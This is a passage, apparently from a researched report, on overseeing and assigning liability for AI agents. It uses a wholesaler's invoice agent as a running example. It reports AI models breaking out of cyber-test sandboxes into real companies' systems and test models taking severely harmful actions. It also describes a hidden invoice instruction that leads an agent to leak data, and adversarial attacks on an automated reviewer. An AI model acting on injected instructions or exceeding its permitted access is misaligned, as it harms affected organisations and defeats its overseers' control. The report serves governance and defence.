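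Hugging Face had to respond to the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and that OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure. The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. Credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face's investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. Without both sets of records, tracing the agents' acts might have taken much longer.

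### What Meta and Google disclosed

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a weakness in an outside organisation's systems. It blamed a configuration error by Irregular and promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts. Irregular told Reuters that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's containment and real-time detection were adequate, and asked how the company authorises tests with weaker safeguards.

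Google's incidents happened in May, and Irregular told Google about them in late July. Google informed the three affected companies and federal authorities, but the public learned of them only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google argued that it didn't need to disclose the incidents publicly because its Gemini model had done no damage and had disconnected when it discovered the mistake. Its head of security engineering said "the model acted appropriately". That judgement is generous, because the model had entered three real companies' systems before it stopped.

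Reports differ on how Google's confinement failed. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* describes Gemini as bypassing safeguards, while Rediff reports that someone had accidentally left the internet connection open. Rediff's version is more plausible because it matches what Anthropic and Irregular have said about tests from the same firm.

### What the companies changed

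Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and moved its own high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. It also added software that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

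Anthropic also now requires testers to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model is told it has no access and then finds that it does, it may infer that the internet it has found is part of the simulation. The new wording remains a clear prohibition even when someone has misconfigured the environment.

OpenAI moved its research tests into small virtual machines and restricted their network access. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning during all training and testing with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

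OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an agent could continue for up to an hour even if everyone met their targets. That would be much faster than the weeks that passed between May and July, but the PocketOS agent deleted its database in nine seconds. Alerts help with problems that build up slowly, but fast, irreversible actions need an enforced limit or a built-in delay.

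In Google's case, the only change made public was Irregular's revision of its testing processes. Irregular says it has fixed all known problems on its side.

Better models may reduce the need for such measures, but they haven't removed it. When Anthropic recreated a test with mixed signals about whether the systems were real, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they could behave better on real systems.

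### When one organisation writes the rules, runs the agents and checks the results

These incidents are a poor guide to how often ordinary business agents break out, because the companies had instructed the models to attack something, often for many hours. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. Most runs may be uneventful even under test conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions on the open internet in 10 of 122 tests, about 8 percent, according to Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system*.

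The organisational failures are more likely to recur elsewhere. The AI companies chose the limits, put the agents to work and judged whether the limits had held, sometimes sharing this work with a contractor they had hired. Anthropic and Irregular both assumed that the environment had no internet access, and nobody else was in a position to question that. Because several companies used the same contractor, similar errors affected all of them. Besides the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test at Irregular.

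Self-checking did produce some results. Anthropic found its own incidents and later published a harsher explanation than its first. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had let a test continue after an alert. Both companies also brought in outside investigators. But an organisation that checks itself also decides when to look and how much to reveal. Anthropic started looking only because another company had published bad news, and Google kept its incidents from the public until a journalist asked.

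The wholesaler has the same weakness on a smaller scale if Ana Ruiz writes the agent's rules, supervises its work and reviews its records. It could ask someone from another department to test the sandbox and read a sample of the records every month. Any clerk should be able to stop the agent, but restarting it after a serious incident should require the agreement of someone who doesn't depend on it to get the invoices paid.

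## Human approval and the people who answer for an agent

Several of the food wholesaler's limits depend on a person's decision. A clerk has to approve payments between $2,000 and $10,000, and the enforcement point can send other doubtful actions to staff for review. These limits work only if the reviewer has the right information and enough time to use it. Someone also has to answer for the agent when the reviewer makes a mistake.

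### What a reviewer needs to see

OpenAI wants an approval request to state the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because a reviewer learns very little from the name of a familiar service. "Send the March supplier totals to the outside auditor" is much better than "Use email?", which gives Ben, the clerk, nothing to check.

Even that may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices for a user who wants the auditor to receive only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then ask to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer has to know what went into the file several steps earlier to spot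 the problem.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
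| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of the last screen over the log is less certain, since the plausible effect ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Reviewers at work would probably do worse, because they see far fewer bad requests and have other things to do.

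The facts shown to the reviewer should come from software that records what the agent did, because a manipulated agent may describe its actions misleadingly. Hossain and colleagues built such a monitor, which detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations in a separate test, and a reviewer gets no warning about the ones it misses. If the details of an action change after approval, the software should check the action again.

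Many current approval requests fall well short of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 31 of them the request showed a command without explaining its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should also show whether the user could undo the action.

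### Where approval belongs

Human approval is most useful immediately before an agent does something that would be costly or hard to reverse. OpenAI's examples are changing live systems, moving sensitive data, and taking significant financial or external actions.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying prohibitions first and permissions second, so that a person sees only the requests that neither settles. At the wholesaler, Ben would see the $8,000 invoice but not a matching one for $300.

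Another option is to approve a whole plan before the agent starts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of requests for individual actions. The gap suggests that users engage more with plans, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since some may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

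However, a plan can't describe what a poisoned invoice will later lead the agent to do. Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (2026), an account of a discussion among companies' chief lawyers, favours workflows with defined checkpoints and a limited scope at each step. For instance, Ben could approve a list of payments on Monday morning, and the payment software could refuse any payment that isn't on it.

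### The arithmetic of reviewer load

Suppose an agent at a larger company takes 2,000 actions a day and the policy refers 3 percent of them to a person. At three minutes each, those 60 requests take three hours.

The load grows in proportion to the number of agents:

| Agents | Requests a day | Hours of review | Time per request if one person handles them all in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 3 | 8 minutes |
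| 5 | 300 | 15 | 96 seconds |
| 10 | 600 | 30 | 48 seconds |
| 50 | 3,000 | 150 | Under 10 seconds |

Reviewing requests from ten agents would keep almost four people busy all day. If one person reviewed requests from fifty agents, each request would get less time than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent per request on the most basic screen. On that screen, the volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

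The company could hire more reviewers or refer fewer actions. To keep the load at three hours with ten agents, it would have to cut the share of referred actions from 3 percent to 0.3 percent and let software decide the other 540 cases. Even if the average load is manageable, agents may have to wait when requests arrive together, since one reviewer needs an hour to clear 20 of them.

It is still unclear how many agents one person can safely supervise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to find out how many an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

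### How often people approve without scrutiny

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

A controlled experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the request came early in a session, but about 5 percent did when it came after 50 or more requests. The reviewer of a single agent in the example above would reach 50 requests every day.

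Anthropic published these results to support a change to its product, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment. People protecting their own systems might be more careful. But Anthropic also found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval contributed to the problem.

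*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. This matters when the wholesaler considers raising its agent's payment limit, because three months of Ben approving every payment could mean either that the agent has done well or that Ben has stopped checking. Ana Ruiz, the agent's owner, could test whether he is still checking by occasionally adding a false invoice to the queue, with payment disabled.

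Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

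The third group, which used standing rules, did worst. About 60 percent of the excessive actions went ahead, compared with about 40 percent when people judged every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Only "allow" and "never" rules settle a question in advance. A company can improve on this arrangement by having someone other than the daily reviewer write the "never" rules.

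### Automated reviewers

Anthropic addresses reviewer fatigue with auto mode, in which a separate model checks each of Claude Code's tool calls. This check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans.

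In the experiment with paid testers, the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0 percent. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that it allowed. Because the testers rarely refused anything, using both reviews would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 percent, and 110 dangerous commands would still have got through.

Anthropic's other evidence is more mixed. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks designed to get past it. The reviewer missed 12 percent of them at first, and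 7 percent after Anthropic improved it.

In another test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time even without it.

An automated reviewer can also lack information. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the reviewer may allow a risky action if the user's intent is ambiguous or if it has too little context about the environment. At the wholesaler, a reviewer with no access to delivery notes couldn't detect that a $1,900 invoice was for missing goods. OpenAI holds that advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not occur automatically. The same caution makes sense for a model that can block actions but sometimes makes mistakes about them.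 Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Mondaq's *AI Agents Shouldn’t Go Where Humans Cannot See* argues that people already can't follow every step the most advanced agents take, so they should supervise the systems that monitor agents. This would lighten the load, since staff could review a sample of the monitor's decisions at their own pace. But they would be too slow to stop fast, irreversible actions, which still need an enforced limit.

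### Presenting an agent as an employee

Some companies give agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects how managers check an agent's work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23 percent said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

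In the experiment, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with deliberate errors. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the documents came from an AI tool, from an AI employee called ALEX-3 or from a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same in each case. The final analysis covered 813 managers.

Across the whole sample, presenting the AI as an employee made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The effects appeared only among managers whose companies already had agents on their charts:

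| Outcome in this subgroup | With "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | Down 0.07, or about 16% |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them money | 50% | Up 22 points, or 44% |
| Accountability managers assigned to themselves | 51% | Down 9 points |
| Accountability managers assigned to the AI system | 19% | Up 8 points |

Because the accuracy score counts both missed errors and false alarms, it shows that managers in the subgroup reviewed the documents less well. They also felt less accountable and more often asked someone else to check.

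These results are only suggestive because they rest on a small part of the sample. If the subgroup made up the same 23 percent of the final sample, it had about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each description. The evidence that the subgroup differed from other managers is also weaker for accountability than for escalation. Companies with agents on their charts tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, although Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' use of AI did not explain the pattern.

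The descriptions differed in how long the AI had been in use, as well as in the word "employee". Managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Length of service alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the human Alex had also been there for six months and review accuracy did not fall in that group.

Some summaries leave out these limits. BCG, the consultancy whose researchers worked on *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), summarises the findings as 18 percent fewer errors identified in a study of more than 1,200 managers. It doesn't mention that the effect was confined to a subgroup.

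The increase in escalation may not be all bad. In the same subgroup, the "AI employee" description also raised a combined score for how well managers' choices matched the need for another review. The score counts a manager as right to request one after doing badly and right not to after doing well. So although Wiles describes managers as "kicking it down the road" in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, some of the extra requests were probably for work that needed a second look. Somebody still had to find time for those reviews.

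### The case for employee-style controls

Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, argue that companies should adapt the controls they already use for employees. ODSC's *Does Your AI Need a Boss?* lists such controls, including defined responsibilities, restricted access to confidential material, supervision and mandatory escalation.

The lawyers start from the premise that a company keeps its legal obligations when it delegates work to AI. They distinguish access to a system from authority to use it, and want technical safeguards to back up written instructions. They also recommend periodically testing whether agents with significant authority wait for human approval and resist attempts to expand their powers. If an agent exceeds its authority, the company could restrict its permissions, reconfigure or retrain it, suspend it, or retire it.

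This advice is compatible with the experiment, because Chandrasekhar and colleagues write about how companies control agents, while Wiles and colleagues tested how companies describe them. The wholesaler can give its invoice agent a spending limit and a supervisor without giving it a human name. It could list the agent in its inventory as "invoice agent, owner Ana Ruiz" and leave it off the staff chart.

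Chandrasekhar and colleagues add that if an agent acts improperly, good controls can help a company show that it governed the agent responsibly. That gives companies a reason to keep approval records even when nobody reads the requests. But a log of 600 approvals is weak evidence of oversight if the reviewer made each decision in two seconds.

### Punishment or repair

The lawyers' corrective measures resemble staff discipline but work differently. As one manager told Wiles and colleagues, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI".

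Disciplining an employee can remove the opportunity to repeat an offence, discourage the employee and others from committing it, and express blame. Restricting an agent only removes the opportunity, so it works even if the agent has nothing to lose. Cutting the agent's payment ceiling from $2,000 to $500 reduces the wholesaler's possible loss per payment, whether or not the agent knows about the change. Similarly, suspension gives staff time to investigate, and retirement removes the system from use.

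Reconfiguration is a repair because it changes the instructions or tools that led to the mistake. Retraining comes closest to discipline, since rewards during training can make a model less likely to repeat an action, but it changes the model's future behaviour without holding it accountable for what it did. These measures are best understood as ways to repair or contain a system, and whether the law could go further is a separate question.

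Dismissing a dishonest clerk removes the person who stole the money. But if the wholesaler responds to an incident by replacing its invoice agent with one that has the same model, instructions and tools, the new agent will probably have the same weakness. The company also needs to restrict any other agents with that setup, even if they have done nothing wrong, because a precaution that would be unfair to employees is sensible for software.

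Suspending an agent can still hurt people. Ana's team would have to process about 30 invoices a day by hand, and the company that supplied the agent might lose a contract. The pressure to prevent another incident falls on them because they can act to avoid such losses.

### An owner who didn't design the agent

Wiles told HCAMag that every agent should have an owner who is held responsible if it does something wrong. National Law Review's *AI Agents In the Workplace* likewise places responsibility on the employee who deployed the agent for the task, whatever the agent is called and wherever it sits on the organisation chart.

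This makes it clear whom to ask, but it can be unfair. Ana didn't train the model or write the payment software, and may not have chosen either. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* argues that naming an executive was the easy part, and that doing so often achieves less than a company expects. Many organisations haven't got even that far. BSI, the British standards body, found limited evidence that organisations consistently have clear owners of AI.

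One solution is to separate the duty to respond from blame. Ana can have a duty to stop the agent, explain what happened and arrange a remedy whatever the cause. Blame should depend on who could have prevented the problem:

- If Ana ignored an alert or widened the mandate without a review, she is at fault.
- If Ben approved an $8,000 payment without opening the request, the fault is his. If the company gave him 600 requests a day, it lies mainly with whoever set that workload.
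- If the payment software ignored the ceiling, its supplier or the staff who configured it should answer.
- If the model followed a hidden instruction, its developer may share the blame, but so may whoever at the wholesaler connected it to the payment system without adequate limits.

This division is more complicated when an outside provider operates the agent platform. In OpenAI's view, the provider then often takes on more responsibility for the security of the service, while the customer decides what data and authority to give the agent and when to require approval. OpenAI is itself such a provider, so it has an interest in how responsibility is divided. The wholesaler should settle the details in its contract, including which records the provider must hand over after an incident.

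An owner also needs enough power to do the job. Ana should be able to stop the agent, see its records, refuse to widen its mandate and ask for changes to the software. Suppose she asks for the payment software to check delivery notes, and the IT department says it will take six months. She can limit the agent to drafting payments until the check is in place. If the finance director overrules her, the company should record that decision, and the finance director should answer for the added risk.

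Ana also needs time to check the agent's work. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a mathematical study, models workers who weigh the benefits of checking an AI's output against their own effort. It finds that some will rationally delegate too much and check too little, even if they have no bias in favour of AI. Making Ana responsible won't fix this if the company judges her only on how quickly suppliers get paid. The company should include review hours in her team's workload and reduce the agent's authority when those hours aren't available.

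## What courts and regulators can demand of the organisation

Ana Ruiz answers to the food wholesaler for its invoice agent, but an outsider who loses money because of the agent will usually pursue the wholesaler. The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to apply existing law to the people and companies behind an AI agent, not to the agent itself.

Suppose an olive oil supplier sends an invoice with an offer of a one-year contract to buy at least $3,000 of oil a month, or $36,000 in total. The agent's mandate forbids it to accept new terms, but it treats the offer as part of the paperwork and emails back an acceptance with the company's name typed at the bottom. The supplier turns away another buyer to reserve the oil. A week later, Ana finds the email and wants to cancel.

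### Whether the contract binds the wholesaler

Agency law determines when one party's acts bind another. Actual authority covers whatever the principal has expressly or implicitly allowed the agent to do. The mandate rules out express permission here, but Frankfurt Kurnit notes that implied authority might arise if a user repeatedly lets an agent do a type of task without intervening. If the agent had accepted five earlier offers and nobody had objected, the supplier could argue that the wholesaler had permitted this in practice.

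Apparent authority depends on what an outsider could reasonably believe from the principal's words or conduct. The agent's own assurance that it has authority isn't enough. But the wholesaler gave the agent a company email address, and may have told suppliers that its new assistant "handles your account". A supplier could then reasonably believe that the agent had authority to agree to contracts, even though its mandate didn't allow it. The agent's messages already carry a notice that the sender is an AI agent. Adding to the notice that the agent cannot agree to contracts would make the supplier's argument much weaker.

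The wholesaler could also bind itself afterwards through ratification, which means knowingly accepting the benefits of an unauthorised act. If Ana learns of the contract and the company keeps taking oil at the discounted price, a court may treat the company as having approved the contract.

It is uncertain how far these rules apply to software. In *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the law firm Dickinson Wright cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, for the view that a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, not a legal agent. That view could leave the wholesaler worse off. A company can sometimes escape a contract because the employee who signed it had no authority to do so, but that argument is harder to make about the company's own tool.

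US laws on electronic contracts don't settle the matter. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an "electronic agent" formed it. This holds only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, and courts must decide when it is. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, likewise allows contracts that no person reviewed. The supplier probably has the better case if nobody warned it about the agent's limits. Its case would be much weaker if it knew about them or had hidden an instruction in the invoice to get the agent to accept.

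### Claims for compensation

Even if the contract isn't binding, the supplier may want compensation for the buyer it turned away. It could rely on vicarious liability, which makes an employer responsible for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. If Ben, the clerk, had carelessly sent the acceptance while processing invoices, the wholesaler could be liable for his mistake. The doctrine fits software awkwardly because it normally requires a wrong by the employee, and an agent has no legal duties to breach. Baker McKenzie still expects courts applying it to focus on the company, looking at what permissions, credentials and instructions it gave the agent and how it presented the agent to others.

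Negligence avoids the problem because it concerns the company's own conduct. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper on liability for AI agents, explains that under the basic test, a party is liable if it fails to take reasonable care and so causes harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Courts judge reasonable care partly by industry standards and official guidance, and the claimant normally has to prove the failure.

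The supplier would therefore ask whether the wholesaler had tested the agent with unusual offers, restricted it to fixed templates or required a clerk to approve any other message. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard to rise as practice matures, so precautions that seem reasonable today could be considered careless in a few years.

Such accidents are also getting harder to call unforeseeable. Hawthorne (2026) notes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that leaders of AI companies have warned that even the best safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions. A defendant could use the same warning to argue that reasonable care would not have prevented the harm. Another difficulty for the supplier is that its loss is purely financial, and tort law covers such losses less readily than injuries or damaged property.

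Under product liability law, a claimant might argue that an agent's design was defective because it didn't require human approval for high-stakes actions, or that the vendor failed to warn about its limitations. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, courts would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. But this law mainly compensates people for injury and damage to property, so a wholesaler with an unwanted olive oil contract would be more likely to rely on its agreement with the agent's vendor.

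### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its AI concerned the chatbot on Air Canada's website. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week of booking the first, and did not get the refund.

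In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal held that Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and did not take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

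Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal inferred that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, though many accounts describe the airline as making that argument itself. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot.

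The decision is weak authority for the olive oil contract. It doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended the case poorly, for example by relying on contract terms it didn't produce. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas the invoice agent made a commitment. Dickinson Wright still expects US courts to reach the same result, which is plausible because the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked.

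The tribunal didn't need to know how Air Canada's chatbot worked. The airline provided no information about it, and Moffatt won with a screenshot. The tribunal also assumed that the evidence Air Canada failed to provide about the reduced fare would not have helped the airline's case. A deployer that can't produce its agent's records might face a similar assumption.

### What California's AB 316 rules out

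California has gone further with a statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

This doesn't make the defendant automatically liable. The same section preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The claimant still has to establish a claim under some other rule, such as the general duty of ordinary care, which an analysis by the California Legislature describes as existing law.

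If the olive oil supplier sued in California, the wholesaler could not defend itself by arguing that the agent accepted the offer on its own. It could still argue that the vendor had secretly switched off an approval step or that the supplier had manipulated the agent.

The boundary is less clear when a defendant argues that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. This argument is close to blaming the agent's autonomy, but the section expressly allows evidence on foreseeability. The law may therefore affect how defendants argue their cases more than who wins. Its clearest effect is to keep a person or company in the case to answer for the agent.

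### Whether careful companies should also pay

A company whose AI agent causes harm owes nothing under negligence if it took reasonable care, but under strict liability it must pay anyway. Courts usually reserve strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and for some defective products.

An example shows what each rule encourages. Suppose an invoice agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a supplier to lose $36,000, an expected loss of $360. An approval step that costs $200 a year cuts the chance to 0.2 percent and the expected loss to $72. A reasonable company would adopt the step because it reduces the expected loss by $288 a year, more than it costs.

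| | Company's expected yearly cost without the step | Company's expected yearly cost with the step | Loss left with suppliers if the company adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $360 | $200 | $72 |
| Strict liability | $360 | $272 | $0 |

Either rule makes the approval step worthwhile, but companies will run more agents under negligence than under strict liability. If an agent saves the company $250 a year before these costs, the company gains $50 from using it under negligence and loses $22 under strict liability. Strict liability leads to the better result here because the agent's total cost to everyone is $272, which is more than it saves.

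The result for negligence also assumes that claimants can prove carelessness. If the supplier can't find out that the wholesaler skipped the approval step, the wholesaler may pay nothing, so it has less reason to adopt the step. Interface's paper makes a similar case for strict liability where it is clear who should be responsible but too hard for the injured party to prove carelessness.

The main objection to strict liability is that companies may abandon agents whose wider benefits exceed the harm, because they would pay for every accident without capturing all the benefits. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful, but that liability for negligence can still push companies towards better testing and controls,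 as it has in computer security.

Fault may also be easier to prove than it seems. Anat Lior, another law professor, gives the example of a driverless car that runs a red light. A court could infer fault from the event itself, without examining the car's data. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that pays one invoice twenty times, but fault is less obvious in the olive oil contract, since companies accept such offers every day.

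### Dividing blame among developer, deployer and user

An agent may involve a model developer, a vendor that turned the model into a product, a deployer and the employee who gave it the task. Interface proposes dividing responsibility by the agent's autonomy, on a five-level scale. The user remains largely liable at levels 1 and 2, where they closely supervise narrow tasks. Responsibility starts to move to developers and integrators at levels 3 and 4, and they bear more of it at level 5, where the agent decides and acts with little human involvement.

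The model for this is British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. Responsibility passes to the company behind the technology, on the principle that whoever controls the risk should answer for it.

The comparison with cars is weaker for business agents because a passenger doesn't decide how autonomous the car is, whereas the wholesaler decides this for its agent by setting payment ceilings, connecting tools and choosing when a clerk must approve an action. If liability moved to the developer whenever an agent ran without supervision, a deployer could reduce its own responsibility by removing the supervision. As with blame inside the company, it makes more sense to ask who could have prevented the failure at reasonable cost. Lior takes a similar view. She told Axios that leading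 AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies which host or deploy the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

Contracts can then change who pays. Suppose a court finds that the olive oil supplier lost $20,000, and attributes 70 percent of the fault to the wholesaler and 30 percent to the agent's vendor. The wholesaler's share is $14,000 and the vendor's is $6,000. If the wholesaler had agreed to cover the vendor's liabilities, it might have to pay all $20,000. Dickinson Wright reports that one major AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms don't bind consumers or regulators, according to Frankfurt Kurnit, and courts may be sceptical of a party that disclaims responsibility for an agent it designed or controlled.

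The vendor may also face claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant's discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells AI screening tools, could be liable as the agent of the employers using them. The ruling did not decide whether anyone had discriminated.

### What a court can see and order

A lawsuit needs someone with a claim, so courts usually act only after harm has occurred. But once a case begins, each side can often obtain the other's records, and a court can order a company to change its conduct as well as pay.

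In the cases against OpenAI over its agents' intrusions, states are seeking both penalties and limits on how the company develops models. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. California and other states sued in November 2026. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that California wants civil penalties and accuses OpenAI of testing highly capable models without proper oversight. According to Dickinson Wright, Florida has asked for a court order, as well as money, that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party.

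A court that granted that order would impose controls before the next incident, much as a regulator might. Companies can seek similar orders against one another. Amazon sought one to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of Amazon customers' accounts.

Laws against hacking generally require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, so they are hard to apply to unintended acts by agents. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to address this gap. The bill, which has not become law, would expose both those who build agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something.

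### What brings a company under a regulator

Regulators can act without waiting for an injured party to sue. But each has authority only over certain activities, and few rules depend on whether a company uses an AI agent.

| Authority or law | What triggers it | What it can see | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Dealing with consumers | Terms, marketing and how the product works | Mostly after a breach, though it may press for changes before launch |
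| UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Handling personal data | Evidence of how the company protects data | Duties apply before and during use; penalties follow a breach |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Regulated financial activity | A firm's systems, controls and incident reports | Authorisation and controls come first; sanctions follow a breach |
| FINRA | Being a US brokerage member | Supervisory procedures and business records | Supervision comes first; sanctions follow a breach |
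| EU AI Act | Listed high-risk uses and certain AI interactions or content | Technical documents and logs | Controls come first; fines follow a breach |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm to a person from a defective product | Evidence that a court orders the defendant to disclose | Payment after harm |
| New York, California and Illinois AI safety laws | Developing the most advanced models | Safety frameworks and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois | Safety duties come first; penalties follow a breach |

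The invoice agent might trigger very few of these. Its suppliers are businesses, so consumer law hardly applies. The agent may handle personal data, such as a driver's name on a delivery note, and a UK wholesaler would then have to comply with data protection law.

### The UK regulators' position on existing law

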